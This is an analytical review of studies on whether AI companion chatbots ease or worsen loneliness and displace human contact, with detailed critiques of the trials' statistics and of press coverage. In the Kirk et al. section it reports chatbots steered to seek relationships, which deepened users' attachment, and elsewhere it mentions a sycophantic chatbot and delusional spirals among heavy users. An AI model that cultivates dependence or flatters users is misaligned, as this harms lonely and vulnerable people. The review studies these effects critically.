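Guingrich and Graziano argue that the pattern is more complicated than the average suggests. People who wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more. According to the abstract, initial loneliness did not predict seeing it as humanlike. However, their measure of impact ignored direction, so a high score could mean that Replika had greatly helped or greatly harmed someone's relationships. They also couldn't randomly assign people to see a chatbot as humanlike,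 so those who did may have differed in other ways.

The trial that Li describes compared a chatbot with human company rather than with word games. Li's co-authors included Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also conducted the year-long survey of chatbot use and social connection. The researchers built a supportive chatbot called Sam on GPT-4o mini and instructed it to listen actively, validate feelings and show care. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both among those who texted Sam and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

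In the short term, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so coldness does not explain its failure. The article adds that students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

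A simpler explanation is that students could become friends with their human partners. By the end, a third of the peer group had exchanged contact details. Gaining an acquaintance makes a student less isolated as well as less lonely, but talking to the chatbot, Sam, doesn't add to the number of people a student knows.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the chatbot, because the student pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, which may have helped them trust each other. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. But memory may matter less than one would expect. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants' chatbots access to past conversations, and this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them. The result for loneliness might have been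 different.

Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so they had little room to improve. That can't explain why a peer helped and Sam did not, but it makes the result a poor guide to people in worse circumstances. Dunn points out that students have many opportunities to meet others, and that a chatbot might be more valuable to isolated people such as some elderly adults. Someone who is housebound and has nobody to text may otherwise have no conversation at all. Still, Sam did no better than writing a daily sentence in a journal, which is a reason to doubt that a chatbot would help them.

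### The two versions of the MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues ran a longer and larger trial using GPT-4o, but it had no group that went without a chatbot. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

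The trial is unusual in measuring isolation as well as loneliness, using the six-question Lubben scale. On average, participants finished the four weeks less lonely but with less human contact. Critics of companion chatbots would expect both changes if a chatbot made people feel better while replacing their friends, but neither can be attributed to the chatbot because the trial had no comparison group without one. Participants in the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues became less lonely just from answering questions, and people can see less of others over a month for reasons such as exams or bad weather.

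The first version of the paper, released in March 2025, reported that voice chatbots initially seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that these advantages shrank among heavy users. It also reported small differences between conversation topics. The abstract's most widely quoted finding was that people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Fortune (2025) opened its story by saying that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier.

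In October 2025 the team revised the paper, reporting no significant effects of the assigned conditions in the new abstract. The voice and the topic changed how people and the chatbot talked to each other, but did not measurably change how participants fared. The earlier claims about voice depended largely on statistical interactions between the type of chatbot and the amount of use, and such findings are often unstable. The team still reported an association between heavier use and worse outcomes, but they had not randomised the amount of use.

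### Why minutes of use are not a randomised result

Fang and colleagues asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and let them decide how much longer to stay. Suppose a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, and she then talks to the chatbot for 20 minutes a night and reports more loneliness at the end of the month. The regression would link her long conversations with her loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on it. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start wouldn't help, because the break-up came later.

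Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, criticised the March version on these grounds. They thought it implausible that such brief conversations could make people much lonelier, since even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. They thought people who were already distressed probably sought out the chatbot more. They also noted that the effects were small. The largest one they discuss is a difference in how much people socialised depending on the conversation topic. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, which would account for only a quarter of one percent of the variation.

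One of their statistical arguments is mistaken. They imagine a man who starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, uses the chatbot heavily and improves to 22. They argue that the regression would still associate his heavy use with loneliness, because 22 is a high score. But the regression also includes his starting score, so it would predict a final score well above 22, and his improvement would count as evidence that heavy use is associated with less loneliness. Their general objection is still sound. A short questionnaire measures initial loneliness imperfectly, so adjusting for it doesn't fully remove the original difference between heavy and light users.

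Ophir and colleagues recommend that future trials assign people at random to different amounts of use. Random assignment would settle the matter much better than further statistical adjustment. They also warn that their criticism is not evidence that chatbots are safe, because four weeks of light use could not reveal harms that take longer to develop or need more exposure.

Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the results. The widely reported association was unflattering to the company, so there is no obvious sign that this interest shaped the March version. Independent teams should still repeat the trial, preferably with a group that uses no chatbot.

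### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues asked whether people might come to want a chatbot's company more while enjoying it less. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish the pleasure of an experience (liking) from the desire to repeat it (wanting). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to return to a slot machine that is no longer much fun.

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly Meta's Llama 3.1 sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait and can be added at different strengths or subtracted. They made five versions, ranging from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (very warm, with jokes, apparent feelings and claims of personal experience). They call the strength a dose, although it measures the chatbot's manner, not how long people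 used it. They also assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

In the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in all, and ratings of the cold versions had risen by slightly more. So people tired slightly of the warm chatbots, while others got used to the cold ones.

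By contrast, measures of wanting rose. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew over the month in every group, somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. People who had used the warm versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment and understanding usually deepen together in a friendship, but participants felt less understood by the chatbot as they became more attached to it. This decline in feeling understood was steepest among those with the warmest versions.

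Most of the increase in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of it may have been ordinary regret at the end of a pleasant routine, but that wouldn't explain why distress was higher with the warm versions throughout. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the warmth caused this difference. But reporting a little more sadness on a questionnaire is much milder than the dependence seen in addiction, and Li and colleagues found that very few students kept talking to Sam once nobody was asking them to. Students may have found Sam less appealing than a warm version of Llama, or people may say that they want a chatbot's company without acting on it.

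People found moderately warm versions the most appealing and became most attached to them, while the warmest versions put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at a dose of 0.28. Ordinary assistants therefore already lean towards the range that encourages attachment, even if their makers don't sell them as companions.

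People who discussed emotional subjects with the chatbot relied on it more than those who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. But they found it less helpful, and this gap also widened.

Despite these changes in attachment, four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. This result deserves more weight than Guingrich and Graziano's similar one because the trial was 11 times as large. If the five versions had equal numbers of users, comparing the two warm versions with the two cold ones could have detected a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. The comparison between regular use and almost no use is less reliable because it relies on a separate trial of people who had a single conversation. Participants in both trials may also have kept using their own chatbots, which would have made the groups more alike.

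### Why momentary relief does not add up

Some studies found that chatbots relieve loneliness and others found no lasting benefit, but these findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked how lonely people felt at that moment, which a pleasant conversation can change. The questionnaires in the longer trials ask about a person's relationships in general. Someone who feels close to nobody will probably still feel that way after three weeks of cheerful messages from Replika, because their relationships haven't changed.

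This would also explain why a person was no better than a chatbot in a single session but was better over two weeks. Two strangers who talk online for 15 minutes and never meet again can offer each other little more than attention, and a chatbot is good at that. Two students who text every day can swap news about the same lectures, remember each other's problems and arrange to meet. Chatbots with better memories might imitate some of this but could not introduce anyone to a group of friends.

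A widower who feels a little less lonely for an hour every evening benefits from that relief, even if his score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale never changes. Li was less enthusiastic, telling 404 Media that it is not hard to make people momentarily happy and comparing chatbots to sweets, which are pleasant but may be harmful in large amounts.

Whether the relief a chatbot gives is harmless depends largely on what people would otherwise have done about their loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues describe loneliness as a state that motivates people to seek company. If a chatbot eases that feeling each night, a widower may never ring his brother. If he has no brother to ring, or is too anxious to do so, the chatbot doesn't reduce his contact with people. None of these trials properly tested whether chatbots replace contact that people would otherwise have sought. The decline in social contact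 that Fang and colleagues recorded is consistent with this, but their trial had no suitable comparison group.

### Heavy users, isolated people and psychotic symptoms

The people who became seriously unwell while using chatbots mostly used them far more than anyone in these trials. The chat histories in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* contain more than 20,000 messages per person on average, counting both sides. The students who texted Sam would have needed years to exchange that many. Heavy users also choose the chatbot themselves and talk for as long as they like, often late at night. Researchers paid trial participants to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, which is closer to a chore. It would be unethical to make the trials more realistic by assigning vulnerable people to hours of use every night.

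The experiments probably also included few very isolated people. Universities and online survey panels are poor places to find people who rarely speak to anyone, although a panel may include some. Even the sample that Kirk and colleagues matched to the British census consisted of people willing to complete 21 sessions in a month. Some studies did include severely lonely people, such as a trial reported by PsyPost in which severely lonely students used Replika and became less lonely. But severely lonely students are not necessarily isolated, so the trial provides little evidence about people who have almost no human contact.

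None of the five teams reported psychotic symptoms as an outcome, and none could have detected an effect on psychotic disorders. In the EU-GEI study, about 21 in every 100,000 adults developed psychosis each year. At that rate, the expected number of new cases in four weeks among the 2,028 people in the larger trial by Kirk and colleagues would be about 0.03. If chatbots tripled the risk, it would be about 0.1. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of use changed people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious, but a person can hold an unusual opinion about that without being deluded. Milder psychotic experiences are common enough to study in a trial of a few thousand people, with a short questionnaire at the start and end.

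## What year-long surveys show about use, loneliness and human contact

Trials that last a few weeks could miss a harm that builds up slowly. Surveys that question the same people over a year can detect slower changes, but participants choose how much to use a chatbot, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect. Researchers have used such surveys to look for a vicious circle in which a lonely person turns to a chatbot, sees less of other people, becomes lonelier and uses the chatbot more. Some of these steps could occur without the others.

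### Changes within a person and differences between people

Suppose Maria has been lonely since school and talks to ChatGPT most evenings, while her sister Ana is rarely lonely and almost never uses it. Comparing the sisters would link chatbot use with loneliness even if neither woman's loneliness ever changed. It is more informative to ask whether Maria becomes lonelier than usual after a period of using the chatbot more than usual.

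Researchers can ask this if they survey people at least three times. One common method, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, estimates each person's own average on each measure and analyses only the departures from it:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × chatbot use last time + error

If b is above zero, people tend to become lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. A second equation swaps loneliness and use to test whether loneliness leads to chatbot use. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* explains that the random intercept captures stable differences between people. Older versions of the method leave it out, so Maria's lifelong shyness could look like an effect of ChatGPT.

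The method can't control for causes that change between surveys. If Maria loses her job, she may use the chatbot more at once and grow lonelier over the following months, which would make b too high. The surveys can also miss short-lived effects, since one that lasts a week will mostly have disappeared four months later. If use and loneliness both rise between two surveys, researchers can't tell which rose first.

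### From loneliness to chatbot use

The best evidence on this link comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, in which Folk and Dunn surveyed adults every four months for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the 2,149 participants had an average age of 40. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. In each of the four surveys, they reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as getting advice on life decisions, having regular conversations or seeking companionship. Between 26% and 30% had done so each time, and average use did not change significantly over the year.

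Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt from others and a broader measure of their sense of social connection. On both measures, people who felt worse tended to use chatbots more four months later. Because the two measures agree, the link from loneliness to use is the best supported part of the cycle of loneliness and chatbot use, though both capture feelings, not how much contact people had.

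Hedrih reports that people who had been through a break-up tended to feel less connected four months later, but did not use chatbots more. Most people may turn to friends after a break-up, or the study may have included too few break-ups to detect an increase.

A study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice points in a similar direction. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The study was about mental health, not loneliness. Long-term evidence on adolescents and chatbots is still scarce, so *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls long-term studies a high priority and recommends measuring use and symptoms often enough to catch short-term changes in each person.

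### From chatbot use to loneliness

The evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier is weaker. Folk and Dunn found that increased social use predicted increased loneliness on the single question about emotional isolation, but did not predict a significant decline on the broader measure of social connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that people's general sense of how connected they are is fairly stable, so she would expect a chatbot to affect passing feelings of isolation first. This is reasonable and fits the trial results. However, the difference between the two results could be due to chance. A single question is also a noisy measure, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

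They did control for major life events, including moving home and becoming a parent. This accounts for some of the changes over time that could bias the results, but a gradual slide into depression would not appear on a list of life events. Dropout adds uncertainty. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, while 466 completed three and 704 completed one or two. If people who became lonelier were more likely to stop answering, the survey could have understated the harm.

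Other cohorts give conflicting results. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. People who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice had lower well-being, and loneliness statistically accounted for part of the difference. This pattern appeared only when the researchers compared people at one time, not when they analysed change over time. The abstract suggests the effects may be short-lived. But stable differences between people, like those between Maria and Ana, would produce the same pattern even if ChatGPT use had no effect on well-being.

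In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times in one semester. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. Each standard deviation of additional support was associated with about 0.9 points less loneliness on a scale from 8 to 32. Support in the first survey was not significantly associated with loneliness in the second. Feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about socialising in both intervals, by roughly 2 points on an 80-point scale, and anxious students later became lonelier. Feeling supported by a chatbot might therefore reduce loneliness directly while slightly increasing it through social anxiety.

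Hu's results deserve limited weight for several reasons. Feeling supported by a chatbot is different from using it often, and students who find it supportive may differ in other ways. Hu tried to separate changes within students from differences between them using a random-intercept model, but it produced no stable solution, so the results mix the two. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. Average depression scores were almost identical in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45, with a similar spread), yet the share of students above the cut-off for at least moderate symptoms rose from 55% to 73%.

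The most encouraging result among older adults concerns smart speakers. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes 291 people living alone, among whom frequent users of an AI speaker were less lonely after two months than before. The speaker may not explain the improvement, because loneliness often eases after people join a study, and those in better spirits may talk to a speaker more. Trials can't yet settle the question for this age group. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants in total, and the confidence interval ran from a very large benefit to a very large harm.

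### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

People may misremember how they felt over four months. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* by analysing Reddit posts written at the time. They found users who had mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about the chatbot, and compared these users' posts from the year before their first post in a Replika forum with those from the year after. The three comparison groups were people who posted about assistant chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI.

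Replika users probably differed from the comparison groups from the start, so Yuan and colleagues matched people on their earlier behaviour. They estimated each person's chance of being a Replika user from what that person had posted about, how often they had posted, and how often the posts sounded lonely or depressed, then compared people with similar chances. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,600 and 6,800 people in each comparison group.

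The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if lonely posts rose from 1% to 2% of all posts among Replika users and from 1% to 1.5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be half a percentage point. The method removes stable differences between the groups, but it assumes that without Replika both would have changed by the same amount.

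Lonely language, as detected by a program trained on posts from a forum for lonely people, rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the comparison groups, or about one extra lonely post in every 170 to 230. The paper also gives relative differences of 63% to 106%, which sound alarming mainly because lonely posts are rare. Suicidal language rose by 0.61 to 1.39 percentage points. If Replika caused that rise, it is more worrying than the rise in lonely language.

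However, much of the difference in loneliness seems to come from the comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues list an average change close to zero for Replika users (0.03) and clearly negative changes for the comparison groups (−0.30 to −0.47). Matching can produce this pattern by itself. To find people who resemble lonely Replika users, researchers have to give more weight to people who posted unusually lonely messages that year. Some of these people were having a bad year, and their messages would soon have become less lonely. Replika users who had always been lonely would not have improved like this, with or without a chatbot.

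The starting date is also a problem, because people may use Replika for months before they post about it. In February 2023, early in the study period, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and many distressed users complained on the forums. For them, the first post would mark the loss of a companion, not the start of using one. The researchers also analysed each person's whole Reddit history, so a message saying Replika had eased someone's loneliness could count as lonely language.

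Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that many had turned to a chatbot during loneliness, grief or a break-up. Matching could not fully account for a bereavement the week before someone joined a forum, because it would barely affect a yearly average. The researchers say their findings do not settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad for people.

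### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used Character.AI, a dedicated companion service, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. The well-being score was the average of six answers, each on a seven-point scale, about life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

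Use tended to persist, though that does not necessarily make it harmful. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start were still about 0.4 standard deviations above average a year later, after adjustment for other factors. By then, 108 people had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described them partly as companions rose from 173 to 217. Intensive users were also more likely to seek companionship a year later, which fits the idea that people can drift into an emotional relationship with a chatbot.

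Earlier use had no significant direct association with later well-being. Zhang and colleagues report an indirect one, in which people who used chatbots more at the start also used them more a year later, and that later use was associated with lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives the size of the indirect one, which for intensity is 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03. For companionship and confiding it was about −0.02, although the result was not statistically significant with an alternative measure of companionship.

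These associations are very small. Judging from the spread of the answers, a standard deviation of well-being is about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale. An association of −0.03 therefore means that a person whose initial use was one standard deviation higher would score about 0.04 points lower a year later by this route. Changing one of the six answers by one point moves the score by 0.17, so the difference is equivalent to about one in four of the heavier users answering one question one point lower.

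The second step is also weak evidence of cause, because Zhang and colleagues measured later use and later well-being in the same survey. They adjusted for well-being a year earlier, but someone who became depressed in the tenth month might use Character.AI more as a result. To test how much the timing mattered, they simulated what use might have been between the surveys. The association weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. That could mean the effects of use fade quickly, but we would also expect it if unhappiness leads to use.

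With only two surveys, the researchers could not separate each person's usual level from temporary changes. About half of the participants had used Character.AI for more than a year when the study began, so anyone it harmed early on might have stopped using it before the first survey.

The follow-up lost 63% of the original participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Nearly 60% of the original group had left the site, and more than nine in ten of the roughly 480 who remained took part again. People who had been less happy at the start were more likely to return, as were people who used the chatbots less intensively. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this doesn't show that users became less satisfied, because many of the happier ones didn't take the second survey.

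Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout by estimating each person's chance of returning and including it in their models. These estimates can be based only on what people reported in the first survey, so if some heavy users later became seriously unwell and stopped answering surveys, the correction would not account for that harm.

### Whether chatbots replace human contact

The remaining question is whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. At follow-up, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much time they had spent with others in person each day during the past week. The table gives the associations in standard deviations.

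| Use at follow-up | With time in person | With well-being, through time in person | With well-being, not through time in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The association with time in person is large enough to matter. If answers about time in person were about as spread out as those about chatbot time, 0.17 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a step on the six-step scale. Someone who spends around two hours a day with other people would spend about 15 minutes less.

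But these results can't show that chatbots caused the difference, because in the first survey Zhang and colleagues did not ask about time spent with people in person. Heavy users may have seen fewer people all along, or may have turned to Character.AI after losing touch with friends for some other reason.

Lower in-person interaction seems to account for only about a quarter to a third of each association between use and well-being in the paper's table, although the abstract states that it "mainly explained" them. The remainder was more than twice as large but, unlike the part linked to in-person interaction, was not statistically significant. Even that part is partly a result of how well-being was measured, since two of the six questions were about belonging and support.

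An experiment provides better evidence for displacement. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned people to stop using AI, and found that stopping increased their social interaction and reduced their loneliness. Because assignment was random, the result can't be explained by heavy users being less sociable to begin with. The researchers attribute the result partly to ordinary tasks, so it isn't limited to companionship. For example, a new employee who asks ChatGPT how to file an expenses claim doesn't need to ask a colleague, and so misses the conversation that might have followed.

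This experiment is the strongest reason to think displacement is real, but participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable. Giving up an established habit may also have different effects from never starting it. People who suddenly lose a tool have to ask others for help, at least until they find another way to manage. So it doesn't show how much contact people lose over years of ordinary use.

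Chatbots can also lead to more human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, while the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Yuan and colleagues interviewed companion users, some of whom had practised difficult conversations in a similar way. Whether a chatbot replaces people may therefore depend on whether someone uses it to avoid a conversation or to prepare for one.

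*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that when a chatbot comforts someone well, that person becomes more likely to choose AI over a human next time. This would make displacement of human contact self-reinforcing. But preferring AI for comfort doesn't necessarily reduce human contact, since someone may prefer to discuss a bad day with Claude and still have dinner with the same friends.

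Human contact can also decline for reasons other than chatbots. Pfeifer and Mehl analysed recordings of more than 2,000 people and estimated that daily speech fell by 338 words each year between 2005 and 2019. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so any fall in contact among its users could partly reflect this earlier trend.

No survey has yet followed the whole cycle by measuring loneliness, chatbot use and human contact several times in the same people. The available figures suggest that, on average, the cycle would be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose the association between use and well-being in the Character.AI survey were entirely causal, so that one standard deviation more use lowered well-being by 0.08 standard deviations. Even if people responded to each loss of well-being with an equally large increase in use, the first such increase would be only 0.08 standard deviations, and the next less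 than 0.01. The effect could still be much stronger than average for a minority, and Dunn considers it urgent to find out whether severely lonely people are among them.

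## Direct tests of whether isolation changes the effect

A few studies have tested whether chatbot use affects isolated people differently, and so far they have not shown that it does them more harm. The most detailed is *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a survey of 1,131 American Character.AI users that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. An early version, *The Rise of AI Companions*, had circulated since 2025. Zhang and Zhao also worked on the year-long survey of Character.AI users, and the two samples may overlap, since average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in both. The 1,131 users were surveyed only once, so the results are associations at a single time.

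### Companionship and the number of confidants

The researchers recruited people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots, which excluded anyone who tried it and soon gave up. They measured social networks by asking how many relatives, and how many friends, each person felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters, so the scores reflect support more than contact. Scores ranged from 2 (nobody) to 12 (nine or more of each), with an average of 5.7. Someone who could confide in two relatives and two friends would score 6, and someone with one of each would score 4, about one standard deviation below average.

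Users with fewer confidants were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, but they did not use them more intensively. Among all participants, 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and this share was about 3 percentage points higher for each standard deviation fewer confidants. The link with companionship fell short of statistical significance when the researchers classified people by how they described their relationship with a chatbot, and it did not appear in the chat histories that some participants donated.

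People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale of well-being than other users with similar intensity of use. The gap was only 0.22 in a model that included network size but not intensity. Leaving out intensity accounts for some of the change, but network size is also a confounder, because people with few confidants tend to be less happy and are more likely to want a chatbot's company.

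To test whether network size changes the link between companionship and well-being, the researchers added a term that multiplies companionship by network size. The table gives the results from the early version, in points on the well-being scale.

| Measure of companionship use | Association with well-being at average network size | Change in that association per standard deviation of network size |
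|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| Participant's description of the relationship | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| Share of donated chats | −0.27 | −0.02 |

The estimate of 0.07 would mean that companionship use was associated with 0.29 points lower well-being among people with small networks (one standard deviation below average) and 0.15 points lower among people with large ones (one above). Clinicians fear a difference in this direction, but this one could easily be due to chance (p = .51). The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor of 6.55, meaning the data were 6.55 times as probable if there was no interaction as under the alternative they considered.

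This is fairly weak evidence against an interaction, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.28. If the true figure were 0.28, companionship use would be associated with half a point lower well-being in people with small networks and no reduction in people with large ones. Only about 130 participants named companionship as their main reason, so an interaction would have had to be about 0.3 for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result based on participants' descriptions is more convincing, because 51.1% of the sample described a chatbot as some kind of companion and the estimate was almost exactly zero.

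The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, and found that the interaction lay within their limits of ±0.10. The confidence interval is wider than these limits, so the two are probably in different units. If the researchers standardised every variable, including the uncommon companionship motive, a limit of 0.10 would correspond to roughly 0.4 points on the well-being scale. An interaction of that size would not be negligible compared with the average association of −0.22.

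### Intensity of use and the number of confidants

The same survey did find a clear interaction between network size and how intensively people used the chatbots. The intensity score combined daily time on Character.AI, the number of chatbots a person felt able to confide in, and agreement with five statements, such as being proud to tell people about using chatbots. More intensive users had higher well-being, by 0.25 points per standard deviation for someone with an average network. The product term was −0.11 (p < .001), so with network size in standard deviations from the average:

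slope of well-being on intensity = 0.25 − 0.11 × network size

The slope is 0.36 for people with small networks and 0.14 for people with large ones. It turns negative only above a network score of about 10, which is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Someone would reach that score with five to eight confidants in the family and another five to eight among friends.

The next table shows the implied difference in well-being from a person who is average on both measures. Light and intensive use are one standard deviation below and above average, and the calculation uses the early version's coefficient of 0.51 for network size.

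| | Light use | Intensive use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| Large network | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

If these associations were causal, intensive use would most help people with few confidants. This would fit the social compensation hypothesis, that people who are short of company can get some of what they lack elsewhere.

The researchers instead interpreted the coefficient as the effect of intensive use on the benefit of having a large network. People with large networks score 1.24 points higher than people with small ones among light users, but only 0.80 higher among intensive users. The researchers concluded that intensive use might undermine the benefits of friends and family. The gap does narrow, but only because intensive users with small networks are happier than light users with small networks. Intensive users with large networks are also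 slightly happier than light users with large networks, so there is no sign here that chatbots harm people with many friends.

The study doesn't show that chatbots help isolated people either. One alternative explanation is that people with many confidants had little room to score higher on the well-being scale, since the median answer to its question about support was already 6 out of 7. Another is that unhappy people with few friends may lack the energy or interest to use anything intensively, including a chatbot.

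Another problem with the intensity score is that someone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements would score high on both intensity and most of the well-being questions. The journal article's supplement reports similar results when the researchers separated behaviour from attitudes, so pride and attachment alone probably don't explain the association. But the association did not appear among the people who donated their chats (coefficient −0.08). These donors were less happy than other participants and used the chatbots less intensively.

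Isolation might also matter indirectly, through what people tell a chatbot. Participants with fewer confidants were more willing to disclose personal information to chatbots, and the association between companionship use and well-being was 0.38 points more negative for each standard deviation increase in willingness to disclose. However, participants with one standard deviation fewer confidants were only 0.11 standard deviations more willing to disclose, so this indirect effect would change the association by about 0.04 points. The disclosure scale is also hard to interpret because it measures whether people feel less shy or embarrassed with a chatbot, and those who do may simply be shyer with other people.

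### The abstract and the press account

*The Rise of AI Companions* reports a negligible interaction between companionship use and social support in its results section. However, it states in the abstract that companionship use was associated with lower well-being particularly when people "lack strong human social support", and in the introduction it describes the association as strongest in people with limited support.

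Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own press account, went further, linking intensive use with poor well-being among people with smaller networks and describing the association as strongest when they mainly wanted companionship. Stanford University (2026) repeated this on its news site. Three days after the first article, the trade publication ICT Health wrote in *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) that relationships with AI companions may reinforce loneliness in people with limited networks.

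The coefficients show the opposite. Among people with small networks, intensive users had higher well-being than light users. These intensive users were still slightly less happy than the average participant, which may be what the press account meant, but that was because they had small networks, not because they used chatbots intensively.

Showing that the association is strongest among isolated people who want companionship would require a three-way interaction between intensity, network size and motive. The early version tested these variables only in pairs. It found no positive association between intensity and well-being among people who mainly wanted companionship (the slope was about −0.01, compared with 0.29 among everyone else). The claim might come from this result, but the result doesn't involve network size and appeared with only one of the three measures of companionship.

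The press account may be based on the early version, because Stanford HAI gives the number of chat donors as 244, as that version does, while the journal's supplement gives 237. The supplement consists mostly of questionnaires, examples and the instructions used to classify conversations, and nothing in it supports the claim about small networks. The headline is also misleading, because a survey taken once cannot show that anyone's loneliness worsened.

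### Subgroup results from randomised trials

The most direct randomised evidence still comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that a sycophantic chatbot's effects were not significantly larger among people with weaker social networks. However, their trial compared two chatbots with each other rather than comparing a chatbot with no chatbot.

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues had similar results for loneliness. In the March 2025 version of the paper, they tested whether participants' initial loneliness changed the effect of using voice instead of text, or of discussing assigned topics instead of freely chosen ones. None of the four interaction terms was significant, and the largest was 0.025 points on a four-point scale for each point of initial loneliness.

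They ran the same four tests on human contact, and one was significant. Discussing personal topics, rather than choosing topics freely, reduced later contact slightly more among people who had little contact to begin with. The effect is tiny, though a result in this direction would worry clinicians. The Lubben cut-off for isolation equals 2 on the trial's five-point version of the scale. For someone at that cut-off, the estimated reduction is 0.07 points, or less than half a point on the original 30-point scale.

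Even this small effect may not be real. If the eight tests of loneliness and contact are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will be significant by luck. The standard errors are also probably too small. The trial's 981 participants each answered the questions five times, and one of the main regressions has 4,896 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated the answers as coming from nearly 5,000 different people. In a separate model that allows for repeated answers, the standard error for the effect of personal topics on contact is 0.03 instead of 0.018. With a similar increase, the interaction would be far from significant. The same problem may explain why the October revision no longer reported effects of voice or topic.

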